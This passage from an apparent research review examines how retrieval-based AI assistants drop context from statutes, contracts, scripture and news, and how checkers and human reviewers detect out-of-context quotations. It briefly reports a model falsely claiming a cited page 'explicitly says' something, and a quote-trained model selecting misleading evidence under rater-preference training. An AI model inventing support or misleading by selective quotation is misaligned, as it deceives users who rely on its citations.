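These gaps amount to about four and eight questions, so chance may explain part of them. The researchers also inspected the answers, which gives better evidence, and traced the drop mainly to conditions, exceptions and links between sections that the retrieved chunks did not fully include. The chunks held at most 7,200 tokens (eight chunks of 900), while the agreements were typically 13,000 to 20,000 tokens long. So the model could receive a third to a half of a document and still lack the part it needed.

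A boundary can also separate a rule from an exception in the next sentence. *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) gives an example from the German Civil Code. Section 112(1) allows a minor with the right permissions to make any contract that a business requires. The next sentence excludes transactions that need a family court's approval. In the example, a language model choosing the boundaries placed one between these two sentences. *StrucChunk* (2026) calls a chunk like the second one "orphaned" because its meaning depends on a parent provision that the search may not return.

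In a large collection, the chunk may come from the wrong document. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, searched 362 non-disclosure agreements, which share most of their wording. More than 95% of the chunks that an ordinary system retrieved came from the wrong agreement. That figure counts chunks rather than answers, so the right clause may sometimes have been among the rest. But a model that receives mostly other companies' contracts could easily quote one accurately and attribute it to the wrong parties.

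Better retrieval can greatly improve answers. Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, wrote 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and tested three embedding models with two language models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, between 75% and 95% were correct, depending on the embedding model. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.2 changed the share by only one or two points. Butler and Butler founded the company that makes the winning embedding model, so an independent test would be useful. They also wrote each question to depend on a single passage as far as possible, which makes the test easier than one that requires finding both a rule and a distant exception.

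In the same test, the two weaker embedding models found the intended passage 52% and 53% of the time, but 73% to 77% of the answers were correct. When the intended passage was missing, a correct answer may have come from another passage or from the answering model's training data. A reader who checks the cited passage may therefore not find support for the answer there.

### Causes outside retrieval

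AI assistants would lose some context even if every search worked perfectly. Of the causes unrelated to search, the wording of the request is the best tested. The models Ortu and colleagues tested strayed from the factual account far more often when asked for the distorted version.

Most leading questions are subtler than that. Asked "Which verse shows that biblical law protected slaves?", an assistant may quote Exodus 21:20 without verse 21. It is reasonable to conjecture that such questions also increase omissions. Retrieval may add to the effect, because the search ranks passages by their similarity to the question's wording.

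Hiray and colleagues found that the odds of a correct answer were about 42% lower for questions in the third person than for questions in the first person, after controlling for other features of the questions. Neither form was leading, so this shows only that models are sensitive to phrasing.

Some indirect evidence suggests that pressure for short answers makes models leave out context. In Ortu and colleagues' test, museum labels and social media posts failed more often than textbook passages. But these formats differ in purpose as well as length, so the comparison can't show that length caused the difference. Gao and colleagues got fuller answers by telling models which points to cover, so the models knew more than they had first written. It is still a conjecture that brevity makes models drop exceptions in particular. A direct test would be to request the same answer in 30 words and in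 300, and count how often each version keeps the exception.

Models may also lose context because some excerpts are famous, though this explanation is more speculative. People often quote Taney's "no rights" sentence without the text around it, so the excerpt may appear in training data far more often than the full paragraph, and models may memorize it better. The invented diary of Saipan opened with a much-quoted line from another diary, which fits this explanation, but one case is weak support. Researchers could test it by asking models to continue well-known quotations past the point where people usually stop.

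### Larger or overlapping chunks

Larger chunks keep more neighbouring text together, but they make it harder for a search to pick out one provision. A single vector represents the whole chunk, so a one-line exception has less influence on it. To hold both provisions in the employment statute, a chunk would need about 5,000 tokens, or two-thirds of the statute.

Reuter and colleagues tried three chunk sizes, adding a 150-character summary of the document to the start of every chunk. They averaged the results over settings that passed on between 1 and 64 chunks.

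| Chunk size | Share of the relevant text found | Chunks from the wrong document |
|---|---|---|
| 200 characters | 23.4% | 20.7% |
| 500 characters | 41.8% | 19.3% |
| 800 characters | 42.9% | 35.0% |

Increasing the chunk size from 200 to 500 characters nearly doubled the share of relevant text found. Increasing it to 800 added almost nothing and retrieved many more chunks from the wrong document, perhaps because the summary made up a smaller part of each chunk. A 300-character summary reduced the wrong-document rate for the largest chunks to 29.7%, which fits that explanation.

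Other studies also find that no chunk size is best for everything. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) reports that larger chunks correlate with better results when the search covers a single document (0.41 to 0.57), but that chunk size hardly matters when the search covers a whole collection. *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026) found that, on medical texts, chunks of 128 tokens worked best for exam-style factual questions and chunks of 2,048 tokens for research questions. Questions about rules with conditions may be more like the research questions, but the result may not carry over to law.

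The evidence on overlap is mixed. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a study of Indian government regulations, found that an overlap of 32 tokens raised the share of evidence found from about 87% to 90%, but an overlap of 64 tokens did worse than 32. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026) found that overlaps of 32 and 64 tokens lowered the share by 3.0 and 3.9 points on English articles, though the 3.0-point drop could be due to chance. Overlap made almost no difference on Chinese articles. Repeated text takes up space that other passages could have filled.

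Statutes seem better split at their own section and subsection boundaries. Prior and colleagues compared 21 methods on 525 questions from ordinary people about the German Civil Code. Searching by subsection found 47% of the relevant sections in the top ten results, and searching by whole section found 46%, while fixed-length chunks were among the worst methods. Their system used small pieces only to find sections, so an assistant built this way could pass all of section 112 to the model and restore the missing sentence. Even the best method missed more than half of the relevant sections.

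Whole sections would not help with the employment statute, because its exception is in a different section. Prior and colleagues suggest that a system could follow cross-references automatically, but they have not tested this yet. The system would have to follow them in both directions. Section 4 doesn't mention the harvest exception, so a system that starts from the rule would need a list of every provision that refers to section 4.

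### Adding information to each chunk

In Reuter and colleagues' study, a language model wrote one summary per document, and the system attached it to each of that document's chunks before the search. This simple step addresses one problem, confusion between similar documents, and it roughly halved the share of retrieved chunks that came from the wrong document.

In one example, the question was whether a company called Evelozcity let the other party to its agreement develop similar information independently. Adding summaries changed the top result from the title of another company's agreement to the right clause, which covers information that is "independently developed" by people with no access to the secrets. But the clause is an item in a list, and the result omitted the list's introduction, under which the confidentiality obligations "shall not apply" to the items. Someone who saw only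 the list item could not tell whether the agreement permitted or prohibited independent development.

More detailed summaries, which two legal experts helped design to record the parties, definitions and exclusions, gave no better results overall than generic ones. In the Evelozcity example, they led the search to the right agreement, but to its opening boilerplate.

*Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (Maniyar, Singh and Reddy, 2026) added metadata, such as the document's name and jurisdiction, along with a summary of four neighbouring chunks. The table gives the percentage of retrieved chunks that came from the wrong document.

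| Collection | 4 chunks, plain | 4 chunks, with metadata | 64 chunks, plain | 64 chunks, with metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger agreements | 48.8% | 9.9% | 87.9% | 12.8% |
| Australian court decisions | 38.7% | 25.2% | 86.3% | 77.6% |
| Privacy policies | 18.0% | 11.4% | 78.7% | 79.2% |

The metadata helped most with merger agreements, where a company's name identifies the right contract. The final answers improved much less. Their similarity to reference answers rose from 0.848 to 0.866, out of a best possible 1. Part of that gain may come from the model's extra training.

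That training taught a small model to decline when the passages did not contain the answer. Given a passage from an unrelated document, it declined 99.3% of the time, up from 87.3%. Given the correct passage, it declined 1.5% of the time, down from 53.2%. This is useful, but an unrelated passage is easy to recognize. A passage that states a rule but omits an exception from a distant part of the text looks complete, and the test did not include such passages.

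Another method adds a note to each chunk explaining how it fits into the document. Anthropic introduced this method in 2024. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced failed searches by 35% with the notes alone, and by 67% when it combined them with keyword search and a second round of ranking. Anthropic's tests covered computer code, fiction and scientific papers.

Jalocha and Michelsen tried such notes on Danish and Polish statutes, using questions that depend on a cross-reference. One provision, for example, says only that the police's costs are reimbursed "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)". With the notes, the search ranked the right chunk in the top ten for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones, and first for fewer than 20%. They had removed questions that a search without notes could solve, so the scores would probably be higher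 on everyday questions.

The notes can leave out context. One Danish provision lets the municipal board allocate vacant homes for the elderly, except where section 55 applies. The note for that chunk described the waiting list and the order of allocation but omitted the exception, which the question was about. When a weaker model wrote the notes, the share of Polish questions with the right chunk in the top ten fell from 59% to 42%. Notes also add less when the law already has clear divisions. In Prior and colleagues' test, chunks with notes did worse than plain sections.

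### Searching again for what is missing

An assistant can also read the first results and search again. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) compares a single search of the Quran with repeated searches. The collection stores each of the 6,236 verses separately, so a single search returns five verses without the verses around them. With repeated searches, the model can search again, look up a particular verse or search within a chapter.

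Correct answers rose from 38.9% to 48.9% with the small model Qwen3-4B and from 51.5% to 57.3% with the larger Fanar-2-27B. When asked when the time for the dawn prayer begins, Qwen3-4B confused dawn with sunrise after a single search, but after several searches it correctly answered "true dawn" and cited verse 2:187. The repeated searches increased Qwen3-4B's time per question from 0.52 to 3.45 seconds.

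These scores measure whether answers are correct, not whether the model read the surrounding verses. Each question also has only one accepted answer, which excludes many of the disputes between schools of law. Even so, being able to open the next verse lets a model recover surrounding text, which a single search does not.

*FARSIQA* (Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) describes a Persian system that turns the question into a checklist of facts the answer needs, compares the retrieved passages with the list, and searches for whatever is missing, in up to three rounds. When asked where the author of a certain book was born, it first found that the author was Sheikh Tusi, then searched for his birthplace and found the city of Tus.

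The full system answered 74.3% of questions correctly, compared with 55.3% for simple retrieval. This difference can't all be attributed to repetition, because the full system also splits up questions, filters the results and rejects questions outside its subject. In a separate comparison, an AI judge preferred the answer after three rounds to the answer after one in 80.1% of cases, but a fourth round added almost nothing.

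Searching more made the answers more complete and more often correct, but the share fully supported by the retrieved passages rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%.

Neither study tested hidden exceptions, which are harder to find than a birthplace that the question explicitly asks for. For example, a question about overtime gives no hint that harvest workers have a separate rule, and the first search returns a rule that seems to answer the question. One possible solution is to put standing items on every checklist, such as exceptions, definitions, later amendments and the speaker's identity. The system would then search for "section 4 does not apply" even when nothing in the question suggests it.

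### Supplying the whole document

A statute of 7,400 tokens fits easily into a current model's input, so the simplest remedy is to provide all of it. This removes the first three steps, so a search can't miss the exception. Hiray and colleagues' results slightly favour the full text.

The model can still overlook a condition that is in its input. Hiray and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers that GPT-OSS-120B gave when it had the complete agreement. In 27 of them, it had failed to apply a condition, such as a minimum fee or a time limit. Questions that required a comparison, for example between two possible fees, were especially hard. Prior and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models gave less weight to the middle of a long input than to its beginning and end. The model may therefore be more likely to miss an exception in the middle of a 20,000-token agreement than one at token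 6,200 of a short statute.

It probably helps to supply the document and then ask separately which exceptions and definitions apply, though Gao and colleagues tested this kind of instruction mainly on answers from memory. When a legal code or an archive is too long or too expensive to supply in full, a sensible substitute is to supply whole sections and the provisions that refer to them.

Giving a model a complete document still leaves out context found elsewhere. The full Constitution of 1787, for example, does not include the 1807 ban on slave imports.

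## Can software detect a quotation taken out of context?

A model that has the complete document can still leave out an exception, so it would help if a second program could check the answer before anyone relies on it. Most checking programs test whether the cited passage supports the answer. They can catch many unsupported citations, but an accurate quotation taken out of context usually passes.

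### The standard check

Suppose someone asks whether biblical law punished masters for killing their slaves. An assistant replies that under Exodus 21:20 a master who beat a slave to death had to be punished, and that the rule covered female slaves as well as male ones. A program would check this answer in four steps:

1. It splits the answer into *claims*, short statements that each make sense alone. This answer makes two: the law punished a master who beat a slave to death, and it covered both sexes.
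2. It pairs each claim with the passage the answer cites, here verse 20.
3. It asks a language model whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
4. It divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

Verse 20 supports both claims, so the answer scores 100%. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, call the share of supported claims "faithfulness" when the passages come from a search.

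The answer gets a perfect score even though it leaves out verse 21, which spares the master if the slave lives for a day or two. The model made no mistake in step 3, because it compared the claims only with verse 20.

Adding verse 21 to the passage might not be enough. In a law, a later sentence can cancel part of an earlier one, unlike in formal logic, where a conclusion still follows when you add more statements. A model that looks for a sentence supporting the claim will find it in verse 20 and may stop there, but it also has to look for anything that limits the claim.

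### Accurate quotations that fail

In a 2024 study, Worledge and colleagues had GPT-4 answer questions by stringing together word-for-word quotes from web pages and reference texts. People then judged whether each cited source supported the sentence that cited it. Of 1,383 citations in these answers, the researchers found only three that failed, and all three quoted the source out of context.

One of the three answered a question about the right to property under India's constitution and quoted a study website: "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". On the website, these words are one of two statements in a multiple-choice question that asks students which are correct, so the site was not asserting them there. An automatic check that compared the claim with the quoted words would have approved it, because the two are identical.

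The statement happens to be true, because a 1978 amendment removed property from India's list of fundamental rights. So a program that checked the answer against general knowledge would have approved it too. The same mistake would do more harm if the assistant had quoted a false option, or a losing party's argument from a court decision.

Quoting word for word did not make it more common to take a source out of context. When GPT-4 answered freely and another program looked for citations afterwards, 34 of 193 citations failed, about five of them because they took the source out of context. Quoting word for word mainly eliminated other errors, such as citing a page that only shares keywords with the answer.

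The figure of three in 1,383 is probably too low for scripture and law. A citation passed if the source supported at least one claim in the sentence, so an answer could omit an exception and still pass. The questions also came mostly from Google searches, film trivia and health advice, where fewer answers depend on the sentence after the one cited.

DeepMind had run into the problem two years earlier with GopherCite, a model it trained to back each answer with a quotation (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). The software restricted the model to exact text from the source while it was quoting, so it could not misquote. Human raters found 80% of its answers to one set of factual questions both plausible and supported. But the researchers warned that the model could "select misleading evidence even from authoritative corpora".

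The training may have contributed to this, because it rewarded answers that raters preferred. Raters judged whether a quotation supported a claim by reading the quotation and the document's title, so they couldn't penalize the model for omitting the next sentence in the document if they didn't see it.

### How well do models judge support?

Even the basic judgement in step 3 is hard when the cited text is on the right topic. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from about 2,000 places in US court opinions and 750 in legal briefs, and deliberately made some of them wrong. The easiest version replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. A harder version replaced it with another case cited in the same opinion, and the hardest changed only the page number. Models received the citing paragraph and the cited text, and had to decide whether the text supported the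 paragraph's claim.

The table gives results for court opinions. The first three columns show the share of wrong citations that the model caught, and the last shows the share of correct citations that it flagged as wrong.

| Model | Unrelated case | Related case | Wrong page | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
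| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

Models did better on briefs, where Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 82.7% of the wrong pages. Three legal analysts agreed with the intended labels only 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the "wrong" pages may support the claim, and the true detection rates could be somewhat higher.

The false alarms matter because most citations are correct. Suppose 5 of 100 citations point to the wrong page. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 would flag about 3 of those 5 and about 12 of the 95 correct ones. A lawyer would have to check about 15 citations to find 3 errors, and would still miss 2.

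In one example, a court opinion cited page 364 of an earlier ruling on investors in Donald Trump's Atlantic City casino for the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page number to 371, a page about competition between casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and falsely claimed that the page "explicitly says" something similar. It invented support like this for about two-thirds of the wrong page numbers it failed to catch.

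Ordinary text search would have caught many of these errors. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page and the citation included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. Verma also told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. With this instruction, GPT-5.4 caught 73.2% of the wrong pages in court opinions, but its false alarm rate rose to 19.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 51.5%, with a false alarm rate of 5.1%.

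These checks all test for unsupported citations. When an assistant quotes a real sentence out of context, the words are on the cited page, so the quotation will pass a text search. A careful reading of the page could catch the error only if the page also includes the missing context, such as a judge introducing the sentence as one party's argument. Verma's smaller trials with cases that criticize or distinguish each other suggest that such relationships may be harder for models than wrong page numbers.

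To notice that verse 21 limits a claim based on verse 20, a checker has to recognize when a text conflicts with a claim. Das and colleagues found that one widely used checker, running on a 2023 version of GPT-4, was poor at this. A legal expert had labelled 838 claims from answers about European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. The checker recognized supported claims fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.86, but its F1 for contradictions was 0.04 on data protection and 0.28 on the civil code. It found 1 of 7 contradictions in the first set and 8 of 24 in the second, and most of the claims it flagged as contradictions were flagged wrongly. The sample had few contradictions, and a newer model would probably do better.

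A checker that scores well on one collection of texts may not score well on another. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on citations in scientific papers. One general model averaged an F1 of 0.82 on the first collection and 0.34 on the second. For claims that the cited paper contradicts, its F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Anyone who wants to use a checker on scripture or statutes should therefore test it on those texts first.

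### Comparing the quotation with the rest of the source

A program can also compare a quotation with other things the speaker said. Song, Song and colleagues (2023) did this for Korean news in *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*. They call a quotation "contextomized" if its meaning has changed from the original. One headline turned a financial expert's conditional warning into a prediction. In translation, it quoted the expert as saying "A debt crisis, like Greece, is on the horizon". In the article, the expert said only that the country might end up like Greece if it did not maintain its fiscal health.

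The program turns each quotation into a vector and learns from 69,020 articles to place a headline's quotation close to the matching one in the article and far from the others. It then compares the headline with the closest match and predicts whether the meaning has changed. On 1,600 articles labelled by trained students, it reached an F1 score of 0.77, compared with 0.75 for a standard language model trained on the same task.

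That score is less impressive than it looks. About half of the 1,600 headlines quoted someone out of context, so if the F1 score measures how well the program found those, a program that flagged every headline would score about 0.67. The program also made mistakes when a headline fairly combined two quotations, because it compared the headline with only one of them.

More importantly, Song and colleagues excluded every headline whose quotation appeared word for word in the article, because simple text matching can find those. Matching can confirm the wording but not whether the headline kept the quotation's meaning. If the headline had quoted only the expert's exact words about ending up like Greece, it would have dropped the condition and been excluded. The method therefore detects distorted wording, not accurate quotations taken out of context.

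Another approach is to find out which parts of a document led the model to its answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this by deleting sentences at random and measuring how likely the model is to give the same answer without them. After a few dozen rounds, they fit a simple formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here p is the probability of the original answer, b is a constant, and v is 1 for each sentence kept and 0 for each sentence deleted. The weight w measures how much a sentence contributed to the answer. In one example, 32 rounds were enough to estimate the weights for a 98-sentence document. Most sentences had little effect, so the method assumes that only a few weights are large.

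A sentence can cause a model's answer without supporting it. If the model misreads a clause, the standard check shows only that nothing supports the claim, but ContextCite can identify that clause. If the answer came from the model's memory, ContextCite should give no sentence much weight.

But this method is badly suited to finding an exception that the model didn't use. In the employment statute, section 4 grants overtime pay and a later section excludes harvest workers. If the model answers that every worker gets overtime, deleting section 4 will probably change the answer, but deleting the exclusion will change almost nothing because the model wasn't using it. The method therefore gives a weight near zero to the most important sentence that the answer left out.

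Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the weights to check answers. They showed the small model Llama-3-8B only the most influential sentences and asked whether its own answer was correct. On two sets of 1,000 questions, this worked better than showing it the whole text. In the overtime example, it would probably make the check less reliable, because the model would check its answer against section 4 without the exclusion. The weights might be more useful for finding exceptions that the model failed to use, since almost no weight on an exception is a sign of this. A program would first have to recognize that the sentence is an exception.

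### Looking for what is missing

A more direct way to detect omissions is to list what a complete answer contains. Das and colleagues had GPT-4 write 317 legal questions with reference answers, which a legal expert reviewed. They then split the reference answer and the assistant's answer into claims. *Recall* is the share of the reference's claims that the assistant's answer includes, and *precision* is the share of the assistant's claims that the reference supports.

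Researchers tested eight retrieval systems. On the Luxembourg civil code, GPT-5 with keyword search scored 98.1% for faithfulness, meaning the retrieved text supported nearly everything it claimed. The standard check would therefore have given its answers a nearly perfect score. But its recall was only 84.2%, so it left out about a sixth of what the reference answers contained.

Recall gives every claim equal weight. If a reference answer has six claims and an assistant gives five, the assistant scores 83% whether the missing claim is a minor date or an exception that reverses the answer. A test for material omissions would have to mark which claims matter most. Recall also can't detect an omission if the reference answer leaves out the same claim. And because it needs a reference answer for every question, it can compare assistants but can't check the answer to a user's new question.

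Das and colleagues consider precision more important than recall in law because users may find omitted details by searching further. That is reasonable when users know that details are missing, but someone who reads that every worker gets overtime has no reason to search for an exclusion.

Research on *half-truths*, statements that are accurate but misleading, deals with omissions more directly. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of an announcement that said electronic gadgets would be mandatory for India's digital census but left out that the government would supply them. The paper's definition requires the omission to be intentional, which doesn't suit AI assistants, since an omission misleads the reader whether or not anyone intended it.

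Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, instead define a half-truth by whether the missing facts would make the claim's implied message much less plausible. They built a collection of about 15,000 political claims, PolitiFact-Hidden, from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They also built a program called TRACER, which takes a second look at the verdict of an ordinary fact-checker. One of their examples is the claim that utility bills were higher "under the Obama economy":

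1. The ordinary fact-checker rates the claim true, because bills did rise.
2. TRACER separates the evidence that the claim states from the evidence that it leaves out.
3. It infers the message that the claim implies, here that Obama's policies were to blame.
4. It works out what would have to be true for that message to hold, and asks whether the message would survive if each of these assumptions were false.
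5. It looks for omitted evidence about the assumptions that matter. Here it finds that electricity prices rose faster under the previous president, and changes the verdict to half-true.

On 2,000 claims from 2020 to 2025, adding TRACER to one fact-checker raised the share of half-truths found from 37.9% to 66.8%. Precision stayed at about 55%, so nearly half of the claims the fact-checker labelled half-true belonged in another category. The F1 score rose from 0.44 to 0.61; inferring the implied message raised it to 0.51 by itself.

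The labels don't cleanly separate omissions from falsehoods. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) describes PolitiFact's "mostly false" rating as covering claims that ignore "critical facts that would give a different impression". Tang and colleagues counted these claims as false, so their half-true category excluded some of the most serious omissions.

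TRACER also had an advantage that a checker of new answers would lack, because its evidence came from PolitiFact articles in which journalists had already collected the missing facts. The study on curated context likewise concluded that models need selected background material to check political claims reliably, even when they can reason and search the web. A checker can easily be given the rest of the chapter around a Bible verse, but it is much harder to supply the right outside context, such as a later ruling or a tradition's commentary.

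Other researchers look for the missing facts in different ways. In *Debating the Unspoken*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assign roles to models and have them debate the evidence to find what a claim leaves out. The GopherCite researchers had suggested debate as a possible remedy for misleading quotations four years earlier. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) compares a news item with other coverage of the same subject. In one example, about Chicago's dispute with the federal government over immigration, it found a statement by the mayor that the original item had omitted. It also inferred that the omission was meant to hide this context, a much weaker conclusion because a short news item may leave out a quotation for lack of space.

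### Can models see a gap?

All of these methods rely on a model to detect missing text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this in its simplest form by giving models an original text and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, then asking which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code.

The best model at finding missing lines, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 0.71, scoring 0.87 on poems but only 0.31 on code. The three models tested on poems with added lines found those lines almost perfectly. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may struggle to find a single omitted exception.

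Fu and colleagues suspect that language models miss deleted lines because they work by weighing the words present in a text, and a deleted line leaves none to weigh. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing, which fits this explanation. The result also suggests that an assistant should mark any words it omits from a quotation. If an ellipsis replaces the Thirteenth Amendment's exception for convicted criminals, both checking software and readers can see where to look for the missing words. But a quotation that stops at the end of Exodus 21:20 has no internal gap to mark.

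These results are old, and current models would probably do better. In June 2026, the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed 2025 models at the top. An ordinary program that compares two files can find every missing line without a language model, but it can't tell which omissions are material.

Software could look for quotations whose missing context matters by automating a comparison that readers can make by hand. A model would answer the user's question once from the quotation and once from the whole chapter or statute, and the program would flag any difference between the answers. None of these studies tests this method. It would fail whenever the model overlooked the exception in the full text, as GPT-OSS-120B often did with credit card agreements, and it would miss context outside the document.

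| Method | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | Misquotations and invented quotations | Accurate quotations out of context |
| Claim-by-claim support check | Claims that the cited passage does not support | Exceptions outside the passage, and sometimes those within it |
| Comparison with the speaker's other words | Reworded quotations that change the meaning | Word-for-word quotations, which the 2023 test left out |
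| Tracing the answer to its causes (ContextCite) | Sentences that the model misread, and claims from memory | Exceptions that the model ignored |
| Scoring against a full reference answer | Omissions of anything in the reference | Gaps in the reference itself, and questions that have no reference |
| Half-truth detection (TRACER) | Omitted facts that undermine the implied message | Facts missing from the evidence it receives |
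| Comparison of the original with a cut copy | Which lines are missing | Whether the missing lines matter |

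## How do human reviewers measure missing context?

Automated checks tend to pass quotations that are accurate but misleading, so the best figures on missing context come from human reviewers. The largest study that rated context separately is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The study covers news, but its reviewers checked whether answers left out something the reader needed, and few tests on history or scripture do this.

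### The broadcasters' study

Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. They used 30 questions based on real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity each question and requested that the answer use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Some broadcasters added local questions. In all, 271 journalists rated 3,062 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

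To rate context, the journalists judged whether an answer gave "sufficient context and/or relevant perspectives", enough "to allow a non-expert reader to understand the answer". They could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". A significant issue had a material effect, such as an inaccuracy that could mislead the reader.

The table shows the share of answers with significant issues. The last column covers only the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation.

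| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Context | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 11% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 14% | 12% |

Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers, with little difference between assistants. Another 31% of answers had a minor problem with context.

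An assistant's overall score does not reliably show how well it handles context. Gemini did worst overall because of its sourcing, but Copilot left out context most often, even though it had the fewest problems with quotations. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought Copilot probably left out context because it gave the shortest answers, which fits the conjecture that brevity makes models drop exceptions. But several broadcasters found Gemini's answers short too, and it left out context much less often, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

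The 14% figure is less precise than you would expect from 2,709 answers, because they all respond to the same 30 questions. Excluding sourcing problems, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 9% for a question about the 2026 World Cup to 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" A different set of 30 questions could have produced a noticeably different figure.

### What counted as missing context

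One of ChatGPT's answers about climate change was misleading because it left out a number. It stated that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. According to the source it cited, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide, classifies this as the omission of a material detail. A reviewer could also have marked it as inaccurate, since nobody had analysed all 219 events. The two criteria therefore overlap, and some misleading omissions may have counted towards the 20% for accuracy instead of the 14% for context.

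The guide lists two other context failures. One is omitting an important viewpoint, as Copilot did when it cited an article about a radio debate but reported only one side. The other is giving irrelevant information. When the Lithuanian broadcaster asked how Trump had calculated the tariffs, Copilot mentioned that Brexit had helped Britain avoid tariffs on the European Union but didn't explain the calculation.

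The context criterion also covers omissions that may not mislead readers. A Belgian reviewer objected that Copilot had called the spread of bird flu "worrying" without explaining how people catch it. That omission would leave a reader poorly informed, but not necessarily believing anything false. The 14% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often assistants mislead by leaving something out.

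The figures on quotations don't fill this gap. Reviewers checked whether the quoted words and the speaker matched the source, so they were testing wording and attribution:

- Perplexity included a quotation, without naming a speaker, in which Turkey's membership criteria "remain unmet". The original words, from the European Parliament, were that the criteria "are not up for negotiation".
- ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair". The words came from his economy minister, as the cited source made clear.

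A word-for-word quotation that dropped a condition would have passed this check. Reviewers could have marked it down for context, but the study has no separate count of quotations taken out of context.

### How far to trust the 14%

The journalists judged how assistants used reporting from their own employers, broadcasters that want more control over that use. Hiding the assistants' names stopped reviewers from favouring one product, but they could still be strict with all of them. After an earlier BBC round, The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* suggested adding independent reviewers and measuring how often people make similar mistakes. Without that human comparison, we can't tell whether 14% is worse than the rate for a journalist working in a hurry.

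In the BBC's own results, significant problems with context fell from 22% of 362 answers in the first round (December 2024) to 13% of 237 answers in the second (mid-2025). Gemini's rate dropped from 36% to 5%, while Copilot's stayed at about 24%. Some of the improvement may come from easier questions. The organizers had to choose them further in advance for the second round, so they included fewer fast-moving stories. But the second round used free versions of the assistants, while the first used mostly paid ones, which probably made the improvement look smaller.

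When the study came out, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). Searches found no repeat in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a July report on an EBU event, still cites the 2025 figures. The study tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash, so current assistants would probably do better.

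### From news to old texts

The kinds of omission found in news answers apply to old texts better than the percentages do. Leaving out the 29 events that researchers studied is much like leaving out the exception to a statute. Failing to identify a speaker also causes trouble in both. In an answer about Zelensky's clothes, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that he was a cousin of US vice president JD Vance. An answer that quotes Matthew Hopkins on witches without explaining that he was defending his own witch-hunt has the same fault.

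The percentages depend partly on problems specific to news. For example, assistants did badly on the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake because the figure kept changing. The text of Exodus is stable by comparison, although statutes change. All four assistants could also search the web, whereas people often get answers about famous texts from a model's memory.

40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 14% for "Where is Elon Musk from?" "Does the Bible endorse slavery?" is more like the Orbán question because it calls for interpretation, so assistants may well do worse on it than on a question about what one verse says.

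The language of the sources may also matter. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a separate audit of six chatbots, found that nine of the ten most-cited websites were mainly in English, although only one of the six BBC regional services in the test publishes in English. Someone who asks about the Quran in Hindi may likewise get an answer based on English translations and commentary.

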